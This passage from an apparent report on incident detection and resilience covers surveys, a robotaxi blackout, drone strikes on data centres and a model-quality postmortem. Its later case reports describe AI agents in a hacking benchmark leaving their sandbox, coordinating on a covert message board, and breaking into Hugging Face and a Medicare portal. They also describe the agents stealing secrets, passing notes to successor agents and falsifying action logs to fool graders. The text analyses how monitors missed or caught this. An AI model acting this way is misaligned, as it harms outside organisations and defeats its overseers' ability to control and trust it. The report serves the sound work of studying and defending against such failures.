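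The answers also seem to conflict. IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior* reports that 87% said behavioural baselining was mostly or comprehensively in place, but only about half keep baselines for AI agents. They were probably thinking of people, since about 76% keep baselines for user sign-ins. Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that many organisations lack a good inventory of their agents, and a team can't define normal behaviour for an agent it doesn't know about.

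Abnormal AI benefits if buyers believe that they can't do this alone, and 43% of its respondents expected AI agents to receive their largest investment in behavioural monitoring. This commercial interest may have influenced which questions the company asked and which answer it put in the headline, though it doesn't make the answers false. The survey's four-hour figure for investigation and repair has the same limitation.

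ISACA's poll is a useful check, although it covers halting an AI system, not detecting anomalies. The "do not know" answers may partly reflect respondents' jobs, since a privacy officer could be unaware of a shutdown procedure that the engineers know well. It is more telling that 32% of respondents believed they could halt an AI system within an hour, while only 12% said their organisation had a documented shutdown process and tested it regularly. At least 20% were therefore confident without a regularly tested procedure.

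In the IRONSCALES survey, 84% of respondents were confident that they could identify an AI-driven incident, and 77% had experienced one. IRONSCALES calls this a "preparedness paradox", but the answers are compatible, because people who report an incident have identified it, at least eventually. The survey doesn't establish how many incidents they missed or whether they noticed in time. The 77% also covers a wide range of events, including an AI tool that merely summarised a malicious email. Salt Security asked about actions that nobody had intended, expected or authorised, and 49.8% of organisations had confirmed or suspected one.

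The surveys had different sponsors and questions but point to similar weaknesses: unclear responsibility, incomplete records, and slow or untested ways of stopping an agent. The weaknesses are therefore probably real, though the exact percentages depend on the wording of the questions and on who chose to respond. None of the surveys measures how much harm monitoring prevents. That would require comparing similar agents with and without a monitor, or planting harmful sessions and recording how many the staff stopped in time.

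Counts of reported incidents can be a misleading measure of safety. In Salt Security's survey, only 12.5% of organisations could trace all their agents from first instruction to final result, and over 60% needed hours or days of manual work to find out what a particular agent had done the day before. An organisation that installs a good monitor may therefore report more incidents than before, and more than one that keeps no records.

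## Case reports: power failure, military attack and faulty infrastructure

Only a detailed account of a single incident, rather than a survey's count of many, can show how far a warning travelled. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 are publicly documented in enough detail to show this: a blackout that stranded robotaxis, a military attack on data centres, and several weeks of software faults at an AI company.

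### Robotaxis in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of driverless cars on the streets. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but when its confidence is low, the car requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for it before going. In the transcript of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), Waymo's lawyer said the company had adopted this protocol out of caution early in its deployment.

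There were signs of trouble hours before the streets jammed. In a later filing with the regulator, Waymo (2026) gave this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark; for some hours, cars have no notable difficulty with them |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
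| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends the service and hurries to park or recall its cars |

The Voice of San Francisco, reporting on a city hearing in March 2026, adds that Waymo suspended the service around the time it emerged that the electricity company's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic. Those estimates may therefore have contributed to the delay. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, told the hearing that problems with the cars began "almost immediately" as the city went dark. She could have meant noon or nightfall, so it is unclear whether her account contradicts Waymo's.

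Most crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days later, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Several reports mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

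The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) lists at least three stopped cars that directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

### Many small alarms at once

A request for confirmation is a sensible alarm because the car sends it before the risky action and stays still until a person decides. At a single broken traffic light, this causes very little delay. The arrangement failed because hundreds of cars needed confirmation for the same reason on the same evening.

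To see how this happens, suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 cars each have a 1% chance per minute of needing an answer, and that the remote team can give 20 answers a minute. If the cars' difficulties are unrelated, they send about 8 requests a minute, and more than 20 arrive in the same minute only about once a week, so the team seems to have plenty of staff. Then a blackout raises each car's chance to 4%, and the cars send 32 requests a minute. After ten minutes, about 100 cars are waiting, and a new request waits five minutes for an answer. The queue eventually levels off at about 300 cars and 15 minutes, but only because a car already waiting does not ask again.

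When requests are just below the team's capacity, hardly anyone would notice a problem. If each car's chance is 2%, the cars send 16 requests a minute, twice the usual number, and still get prompt answers. Something similar may explain Waymo's quiet afternoon. But by Lorden's formula, a CUSUM that counted requests across the whole fleet and raised one false alarm per 10,000 minutes would detect the doubling in about three minutes. Waymo added such an alert afterwards, so it evidently had none before, or none that worked fast enough.

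Real queues can be worse than this example, because a waiting car blocks the cars behind it. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which the remote team freed them would matter. He also speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, as calling the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timeline Waymo later published supports his view.

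The number of people available to answer is uncertain. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo said at the March hearing that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. However, SFCTA's summary of the same hearing lists the operator-to-car ratio among the details that Waymo declined to disclose. Waymo says it can add remote assistance when demand rises, but it evidently did not do so fast enough on 20 December.

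City staff could see the blocked streets but struggled to reach anyone who could clear them. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge of requests, so the reporting channel failed along with the system it was meant to protect. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually got through by phoning Waymo's chief executive, an option few people in a city have, and asked for the cars to leave the streets (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

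### What Waymo changed, and what critics still want

Waymo's new alert goes off when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, which gives staff more time. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo product director as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. Waymo has also introduced a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

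On Waymo's timeline, the alert would have gained at most about 55 minutes, unless requests had begun to climb before five o'clock. A faster decision also doesn't clear the streets immediately. A Waymo manager told the hearing that the company did not pause the service right away because its protocol was to get riders safely to their destinations.

The drawback of the regional notice is that every request a car no longer sends is one fewer check. Waymo has also had trouble with cars that were not cautious enough. Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) reports that the company recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might keep driving even after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. Dark signals and floods are different problems, but a developer who makes cars more decisive has to know when that is safe.

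In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman argued that after a badly handled blackout, regulators should demand some sort of proof that Waymo could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure. Jeffrey Tumlin, who used to run San Francisco's transport agency, told CNBC that companies should be allowed to expand as they pass specific tests, including one of how quickly confused cars get out of traffic. Slashdot's *Waymo Updates Vehicles to Better Handle Power Outages* summarises the CNBC report.

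Their case is strong because Waymo's most specific remedy is for dark traffic lights. An earthquake could also block roads and cut mobile networks, and information about a power cut would not alert a car to a collapsed bridge. Waymo points to its 24-hour incident team and to data showing that its cars have 88% fewer serious-injury crashes in San Francisco than human drivers. The crash figure is important for judging the cars overall, but it is weak evidence of how the fleet behaves when hundreds of cars need help at once.

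On 4 July 2026, over 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that Lurie then asked California for standards that cover extraordinary conditions as well as typical ones. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported other large events, including World Cup matches. Crowds and heavy traffic triggered this jam, so it isn't evidence that the blackout remedy failed, but it supports the critics' view that fixing one trigger leaves others.

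### A forecast that came first

Five days after the blackout, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again, this time before any reported harm to its cars. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* quotes the company's reason as "the critical severity of the flash flood warning early this morning". KTVU also cites a CNBC report that customers saw a notice in the app attributing the warning to the National Weather Service. An outside forecaster had detected the danger and issued a warning that specified the hazard and the area, and Waymo could respond simply by pausing the service. It later resumed operations.

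Outside forecasts can also miss a flood. In May 2026, an unoccupied Waymo got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that this happened before the weather service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before any of Waymo's internal triggers took effect. Waymo had already refined its procedures for extreme weather after floodwater swept another empty car into a creek in San Antonio in April. Companies can't rely on the weather service to flag every storm in time, and sudden local downpours are probably the hardest to forecast, so the cars also need their own way of recognising deep water.

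### Drone strikes on cloud data centres

The general danger in the Gulf was public knowledge. The Stack reports that at the start of March 2026, Iran was attacking Gulf states with drones and missiles in retaliation for US and Israeli strikes. But operators could not tell from this which building would be hit, or when. The Stack adds that the data centre strike appears to have been the first military attack on a data centre of one of the largest cloud companies, so there were no earlier cases to estimate the risk from.

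At about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on 1 March (late afternoon in the United Arab Emirates), "objects" struck an Amazon data centre in the UAE and caused sparks and fire, according to the status page of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, quoted by 404 Media. The fire department cut the power, including the generators. Nearly 36 hours after the impact, Amazon attributed the damage to drones. In a statement quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, it said that drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE and that a strike close to a third site, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there.

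Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, which TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes as physically distinct data centres that back one another up if one has a fire or a power cut. The strikes disabled two of the UAE region's three zones.

Suppose a company spreads 300 units of work evenly over three zones, each able to handle 150. If one zone fails, the other two take 150 units each and users see no disruption. If two fail, the last zone receives all 300 units and can handle only half. Even under a lighter load, some databases would stop accepting changes after two zones fail, because they keep one copy in each zone and record a change only when two of the three copies confirm it.

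The plan also relies on zones failing for unrelated reasons. If each zone had a 1% chance of being down on a given day, independently of the others, at least two would be down together on about one day in 3,400. That calculation no longer applies when an attacker targets the whole region. As in the blackout, the reserve was ample for unrelated failures but ran out when one cause affected many parts at once.

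Detecting the damage gave no lead time at the site the first drone hit, because the harm began on impact. A fire alarm could still limit the fire but could not keep the servers running. The first strike might have served as an early warning for other sites. The Stack reports that Amazon's zone in Bahrain went offline on Monday 2 March, a day after the first impact in the UAE. A customer who began copying data out of the Gulf on Sunday would have had some hours to do it. A notice about unspecified objects gave customers less reason to hurry than one about drones would have.

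heise's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones* counts 25 interrupted services and 34 impaired ones. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that Amazon said it expected recovery to be "prolonged". Amazon advised customers in the area to back up their data, review their emergency plans and consider moving to another region. Customers who followed this advice no longer relied on a neighbouring zone as their backup. Even another region may be too close, since the same conflict damaged sites in two countries within two days.

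Amazon's statements describe damage to buildings and cloud services and do not identify any AI system that failed. The case matters for AI because a model running only in the affected zones would stop when those zones lost power, however well its operator monitored its answers. A monitor in the same zones would also stop, and the operator could mistake the lack of alarms for a sign that nothing was wrong.

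### Weeks of worse answers at Anthropic

In the San Francisco and Gulf cases, anyone nearby could see that something was wrong. Anthropic's faults were much harder to notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three software and configuration errors lowered the quality of answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025:

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Anthropic's correction |
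|---|---|---|---|
| Some ordinary requests went to servers configured for very long texts | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix on 4 September; rollout continued into mid-September |
| Misconfigured servers sometimes favoured unsuitable tokens | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Reversed on 2 September |
| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of the next token | Late August | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Reversed for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September |

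The misconfigured servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, which users could easily spot. The compiler bug was harder to notice. Before choosing the next token, the software picks out the most probable candidates, and on one of the three types of chip that run Claude it used a fast approximate method to do this. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the best candidate. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug could also appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. Unlike in silent data corruption, the chips were not at fault, so testing them for defects would not have helped.

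The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A small share of requests can affect many users because each user sends many requests. At an error rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 50 independent requests has a 33% chance of at least one error. The actual errors clustered because follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others.

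Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints spiked on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change. On 9 September, Anthropic reported that it had resolved two separate issues, according to IsDown (2025), a service that copies companies' status notices. Three days later, Anthropic announced that one of these issues had also affected Opus 3, according to its own incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

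### Why the evaluations missed it

Anthropic normally uses benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and tries changes on a small group first. It admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

The small share of affected requests would have made the fault hard to detect even with a better benchmark. Suppose Claude normally answers 90% of a benchmark's questions correctly and misrouting a request lowers that chance by 20 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average score falls by 0.16 points, while the score on a 1,000-question test varies by about one point by chance. The test would need about 140,000 questions for the fall to be twice the chance variation. At the 16% peak, about 350 would be enough. An evaluation that never reached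 the affected servers would miss the fault however many questions it used. Sending 100 questions directly to the wrong type of server would expose the fault, but someone would first have to suspect that server.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation too. Anthropic limits when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the faulty answers they needed to reproduce the errors. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look like random variation.

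Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and says it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a pre-deployment test for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method of finding likely tokens with an exact one. These changes address the causes it found, but the postmortem gives no figure for the smallest fault the new evaluations can detect. Anthropic still asks users to report bad answers, which is reasonable because users noticed the problems before its evaluations did.

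### Warnings that leave no incident behind

All these accounts depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo cited trade secrets to keep its number of stoppages confidential at the January hearing. Waymo published the number three weeks later. In the first days after the blackout, several experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to remote staff, but Waymo later blamed the backlog.

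Even if every incident were fully disclosed, the reports would leave out the warnings that prevented incidents. Suppose operators receive 100 correct warnings and act in time on 95 of them. The other five lead to incidents, which journalists and regulators investigate. Someone who read only those investigations might conclude that operators always ignore warnings.

Waymo's lawyer told the regulator that the confirmation protocol had worked in earlier, smaller outages. That is plausible, but he gave no numbers, and outages in which every car gets a quick answer don't lead to public hearings. Waymo announced the Christmas Day pause in its app, but an operator that acts on a warning without interrupting its service may have no reason to tell anyone. Estimating how often warnings prevent harm would require a list of all warnings, including those followed by no incident. Even then, some cases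 would remain ambiguous, because a pause that prevented an accident can leave the same record as a pause for a false alarm.

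## Case reports: unauthorised actions by AI agents

When an AI agent acts outside its authority, it can harm an organisation that has no connection with the agent's developer. The victim may notice first, and the developer may take days or months to learn what its agent did. The table shows the delays in six incidents from 2026, given as a range where an event is dated only to the month.

| Incident | What followed | Date | Delay |
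|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, which noticed first, shut them out | 13 July | 2 days |
| | Hugging Face told the public | 16 July | 5 days |
| | OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents | 20 July | 9 days |
| | OpenAI told the public | 21 July | 10 days |
| An OpenAI agent accessed Australia's Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI knew | August | 44–74 days |
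| | The Australian government heard of it | 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's models broke out of tests, from April | Anthropic told the public | 30 July | 3–4 months |
| An incident in a test of Google's Gemini, May | Confirmation | September | 3–5 months |
| An agent at Meta exposed data, March | The exposure ended | March | 2 hours |
| An agent in an OpenAI training run reached an outside service, 20 September | OpenAI stopped the run and reported the incident | By 25 September | At most 5 days |

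The Meta figure measures how long the harm lasted, while the others measure how long it took someone to find out or be told. A long delay can happen because no monitor recorded the action, because nobody read the record, or because the person who read it could not or did not stop the agent. Of the six cases, only the Hugging Face breach has enough published detail to distinguish these causes with some confidence.

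### Three warnings before the breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. To measure their full ability, it had switched off safeguards that apply when customers use its models, and it relied on an isolated test environment to contain the agents. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes how agents left that environment and broke into Hugging Face in an attempt to cheat on the test. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process users' datasets, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

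OpenAI staff had noticed related behaviour three times before the breach:

| Date | What staff noticed | Response | Time before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team saw this, but agents were still exchanging messages in June | 46 days |
| 27 June | A scan of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to the tests and advised that the run did not have to stop | 14 days |
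| 5 July | An outage, then evidence that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff shut down and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July | 6 days |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the incident as a failure both to notice warning signs and to act on them. The evidence for the failure to act is stronger. In June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders correctly worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. They let the run continue, despite having two weeks of lead time.

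OpenAI does not explain that advice. One plausible reason is that the agents' task was to attack software, so a network scan looked like part of the job. The monitor's threshold for abnormal behaviour was stricter than the responders'. In a test of hacking ability, the type of action reveals little about whether it is authorised, so a responder needs to know which targets are permitted.

The response of 5 July was more forceful. Staff took the compromised service offline, revoked the agents' access and blocked the weaknesses they had found. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. The responders of 27 June had known about it for eight days, but the warning about the agents' behaviour had not reached the people who could have kept the tests closed. Agents were back on the internet within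 about a day of the tests resuming, and by the afternoon of 8 July they had set up a new message board.

All this information comes from OpenAI. No outside investigator has checked its account of who saw which alarm, although OpenAI had little reason to invent details that embarrass it.

### Two halves of one investigation

The attack on Hugging Face's production systems began early on Saturday 11 July. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a monitor that uses a language model to sort through security telemetry. The monitor flagged the attack by correlating several signals, none of which revealed it alone. The company had shut the agents out by Monday 13 July.

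Hugging Face does not give the time of the first alarm, so its lead time is unknown. Its repairs include a change so that a severe signal now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the response to a severe signal could be delayed during the weekend of the attack. According to OpenAI, agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours that weekend.

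The agents' behaviour may also have made the attack harder to recognise. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving rather cautiously while it explored what it could do (Fortune, 2026). A monitor that responds only to damage or disruption would have had little to detect.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, starting before they reached its production systems. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial language models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then used a model it could run on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Operators who plan to use AI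 to investigate alarms should therefore test beforehand whether the model will accept such material.

OpenAI learned of the breach from Hugging Face's public notice of 16 July. It contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. It discovered its own involvement through a separate alarm on 19 July, about unusual account activity inside OpenAI. While investigating, staff found login credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of its own breach. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. Hugging Face's investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server in their evidence. Each company had part of the explanation for several days before they put the parts together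 by accident.

The alarm of 19 July also shows how much can happen between an alarm and a response. These are times from OpenAI's log, in Coordinated Universal Time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | Monitoring tool raises the alarm |
| 14:43 | Agents have stolen access keys and use them to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a server |
| 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |

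The tool raised the alarm two hours and 40 minutes before the agents stole the secrets, but the response took five and a half hours, twice as long as the agents needed. Most respondents in the Abnormal AI survey similarly needed four hours or more to deal with an anomaly. If the tool had suspended the runs by itself at 12:03, it could have prevented the theft, but automatic suspension would also interrupt tests whenever the tool raised a false alarm.

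### Seven hundred agents, judged one at a time

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. It invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to study the agents' behaviour together with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

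The agents divided the work. One found working credentials, and later a first way into Hugging Face's data. Another reproduced the method and published it for the rest. A third gained deeper access and became one of the attack's coordinators, assigning work to other agents. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would inform the others. By the afternoon of 11 July, over 90% of the agents that had been on the board for some hours had joined in.

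Most monitors of agents described so far score one trajectory at a time, so they can miss a collective attack if each agent's part in it looks almost normal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents' suspicion scores normally average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that taking part in an attack raises an agent's score by 0.3. No single agent would stand out. But the average score of 700 independent agents normally has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{700}$, or about 0.038. If all 700 took part, the average would rise by 0.3, about eight times that standard deviation.

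But the monitor has to average over the right group. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents and the monitor averaged over all of them, the 700 attackers would raise the average by 0.007, barely more than its normal variation of 0.006, and the monitor would miss the attack again. To find the right group, it needs evidence that agents are connected, such as records of them writing to the same place. A graph of approved handovers, like the one Skynet uses, would not contain these links unless it also recorded traffic on the service where the agents had set up their board.

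In this case, a simple count on that service might have been enough. About two days before the breach, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first message on the main board, in a place that normally had none. When OpenAI copied the contents on 20 July, the affected part of the service held about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million belonged to messages and shared files. After a first inspection, METR thought that fewer than 5% of the rest came from ordinary use.

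METR reports that the individual agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope but joined anyway, mostly because they expected the results to help them and their peers. A monitor that read one agent's reasoning at a time could have caught many of them, but a responder would then have had to work out that hundreds of separate alerts concerned a single event.

Stopping one agent would also have achieved little. The agent that founded the main board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. Credentials posted on the board were still available to later agents. Even on 19 July, agents running a different model found material that the July attackers had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The response therefore has to cover every run in the group and whatever those runs have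 stored.

Most of the attack had already stopped by the time Hugging Face's defenders ended it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and by early that day all eleven of those that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators had stopped. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process killed them, since the agents had not been discussing an approaching deadline. If those agents had kept running, Hugging Face would have faced a larger and better organised attack until Monday.

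### Would a better monitor have been early enough?

OpenAI says that its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The evidence for this is only moderately strong, because OpenAI improved its searches for this behaviour with hindsight, and its report gives neither the monitor's false-alarm rate nor the message that would have triggered the page. The claim is still believable, because the agents' reasoning was explicit. OpenAI already monitored reasoning before July, but it focused more on agents that help its staff write code than on research runs, so nobody was reading much of the best evidence from the period just before the attack.

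Even a page more than a day ahead would have given staff less warning than the 14 days they had in June. The change to the response addresses the June failure. Staff who receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the responders on 27 June would have had to stop the run, because their alarm was real.

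Whether any model had ever solved a task was another possible indicator, and it was available before any agent misbehaved. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. Long struggles were a warning sign in the desktop experiment with CURA too, although there they predicted failure rather than misconduct. An operator could use this pattern to decide which runs to watch most closely, but OpenAI discovered it only afterwards and it may not hold for other tests.

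The two reports seem to disagree about how far a monitor can trust the record of an agent's actions. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of them small tests in which the recorded action differed from the real one. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts to manipulate these records that it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Perhaps those monitors read a different log from the one METR received, but neither report settles the question, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own. The agents mostly tampered with their actions to deceive an automatic scorer and made little attempt to alter their reasoning, which made the reasoning unusually informative, but agents that expected someone to read their reasoning might behave differently.

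METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which set the period they studied and could remove non-public information from their text. Their remit did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards or of OpenAI's response. There was too much material for people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that ran roughly 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found several errors in the model's work and could not rule out that it had misled them. The approximate counts of agents and messages are probably sound because they rely largely on simple searches of the files, but the accounts of what particular agents intended deserve more caution.

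### Eighty-four days to a government

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Twenty-three days earlier, an internal OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission, though the two events may not have been from the same runs. OpenAI knew of the Medicare access in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September.

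The 84 days consist of two delays with different causes. Between 44 and 74 days passed before OpenAI knew of the access. Unless an outsider informed it, some record of the access must have existed since June, but nobody had read or understood it. OpenAI already knew during the remaining 10 to 40 days, so a better monitor would have shortened only the first delay.

For the government, the second delay matters as much as the first. A portal's operator can't check which records someone opened, close the weakness or warn the people affected until it knows there is something to look for, and old logs may have been deleted by then. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August concerns the Hugging Face breach and doesn't mention the portal.

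The dates of the shorter cases support fewer conclusions. Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July concerned tests dating back to April, and the Gemini test took place in May but was not confirmed until September. A developer must have learned of an incident by the time it disclosed it, but it may have known for weeks or found the evidence only the day before. The evidence had survived for months, so a complete lack of signals is the least likely explanation for the delay.

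Quick responses shortened the harm but came after it had begun. Meta's agent exposed data for two hours in March, a short time compared with the other cases but long enough for somebody to copy it. In OpenAI's incident of 20 September, an alarm reached someone able to act, and OpenAI stopped the affected run. This limited what the agent could do next, but the agent had already reached an outside service.

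### Which incidents become public

The six published cases are a biased sample. An incident becomes public if the victim notices it and reports it publicly, or if the developer finds and discloses it. Hugging Face had its own monitor and staff who could reconstruct thousands of actions, and it was willing to publish within days. A small company with the same intruder might have noticed nothing. Cases in which an alarm stopped an agent in time are also likely to be missing.

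The delays in the table are probably shorter than those across all incidents, because the list leaves out recent incidents that are slow to surface. For example, a list made in early October 2026 can't include an incident from June that will take six months to surface.

Most of these incidents also happened during tests or training, sometimes with safeguards switched off. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software its customers use. This is the developer's own estimate, but it is a good reason not to assume that such incidents are as frequent in ordinary products as in tests.

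Disclosure also depends on incentives. METR admits that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions. On 28 July, the day before it agreed the scope of its work with OpenAI, METR had published a post calling for independent investigations that would also cover the causes of misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies address them. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

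## How detection fits into a resilience plan

In June 2026, OpenAI's staff correctly traced an alarm to the tests that had triggered it, but let the tests continue. They had two weeks of lead time from the monitor but no plan for pausing the tests in response to a warning. Such planning is part of resilience, the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to disruption.

### Four goals, with and without an alarm

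Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues (2021), in *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, NIST's handbook for engineers, assume that an attacker will get past an organisation's defences and stay in its systems for a long time. The organisation's task is to keep its essential work going anyway. The table gives their four goals, with examples of how each might apply to an AI system:

| Goal | Meaning | What a monitor contributes | What helps without an alarm |
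|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Stay prepared for trouble | A record of near misses | Contingency plans and news of attacks on others |
| Withstand | Keep essential functions going | An alarm that starts a fallback mode in time | Spare capacity, separate networks, narrow permissions |
| Recover | Restore functions during and after the trouble | Evidence of the damage, and of whether the restored system behaves normally | Clean backups |
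| Adapt | Change the system or its tasks as conditions change | Data on late, false and missing alarms | Redesign ahead of a predicted change |

An organisation can withstand an attack that it never detects. Ross and colleagues make this point because staff may overlook an intruder or mistake the traces for a user's error. Monitoring is one of the 14 resilience techniques they list, and several of the others limit damage whether or not anyone detects the attack. For example, an agent with read-only access to a customer file cannot delete it.

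Another technique is to rebuild servers regularly. If an operator rebuilds an agent's server from a clean copy every 24 hours, and intruders arrive at random times, an unnoticed intruder stays for 12 hours on average. This won't help if an intruder needs only five minutes, or can return the same way after each rebuild.

Suppose an operator faces 100 equally harmful incidents. A monitor catches 60, and staff act in time to stop 48 of those, so 52 do their full damage. Narrower permissions that cut the damage of every incident by three quarters would leave the equivalent of 25 full incidents. Using both measures would leave the equivalent of 13. In this invented case, the permissions prevent more damage than the monitor, so an operator with little money should start with them.

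A monitor matters more during recovery. Ross and colleagues say it is hard then to decide how far to trust the restored system, since an attacker may use the confusion to get back in. OpenAI's staff rebuilt a compromised service in July 2026, and agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming.

Ross and colleagues place anomaly detection mainly under the objective "understand", which supports all their other objectives. That objective also includes knowing which resources the essential work depends on. The hospital whose AI and backup share one cloud provider could find that dependency in a diagram, long before any monitor raised an alarm.

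### "Detect" among six functions

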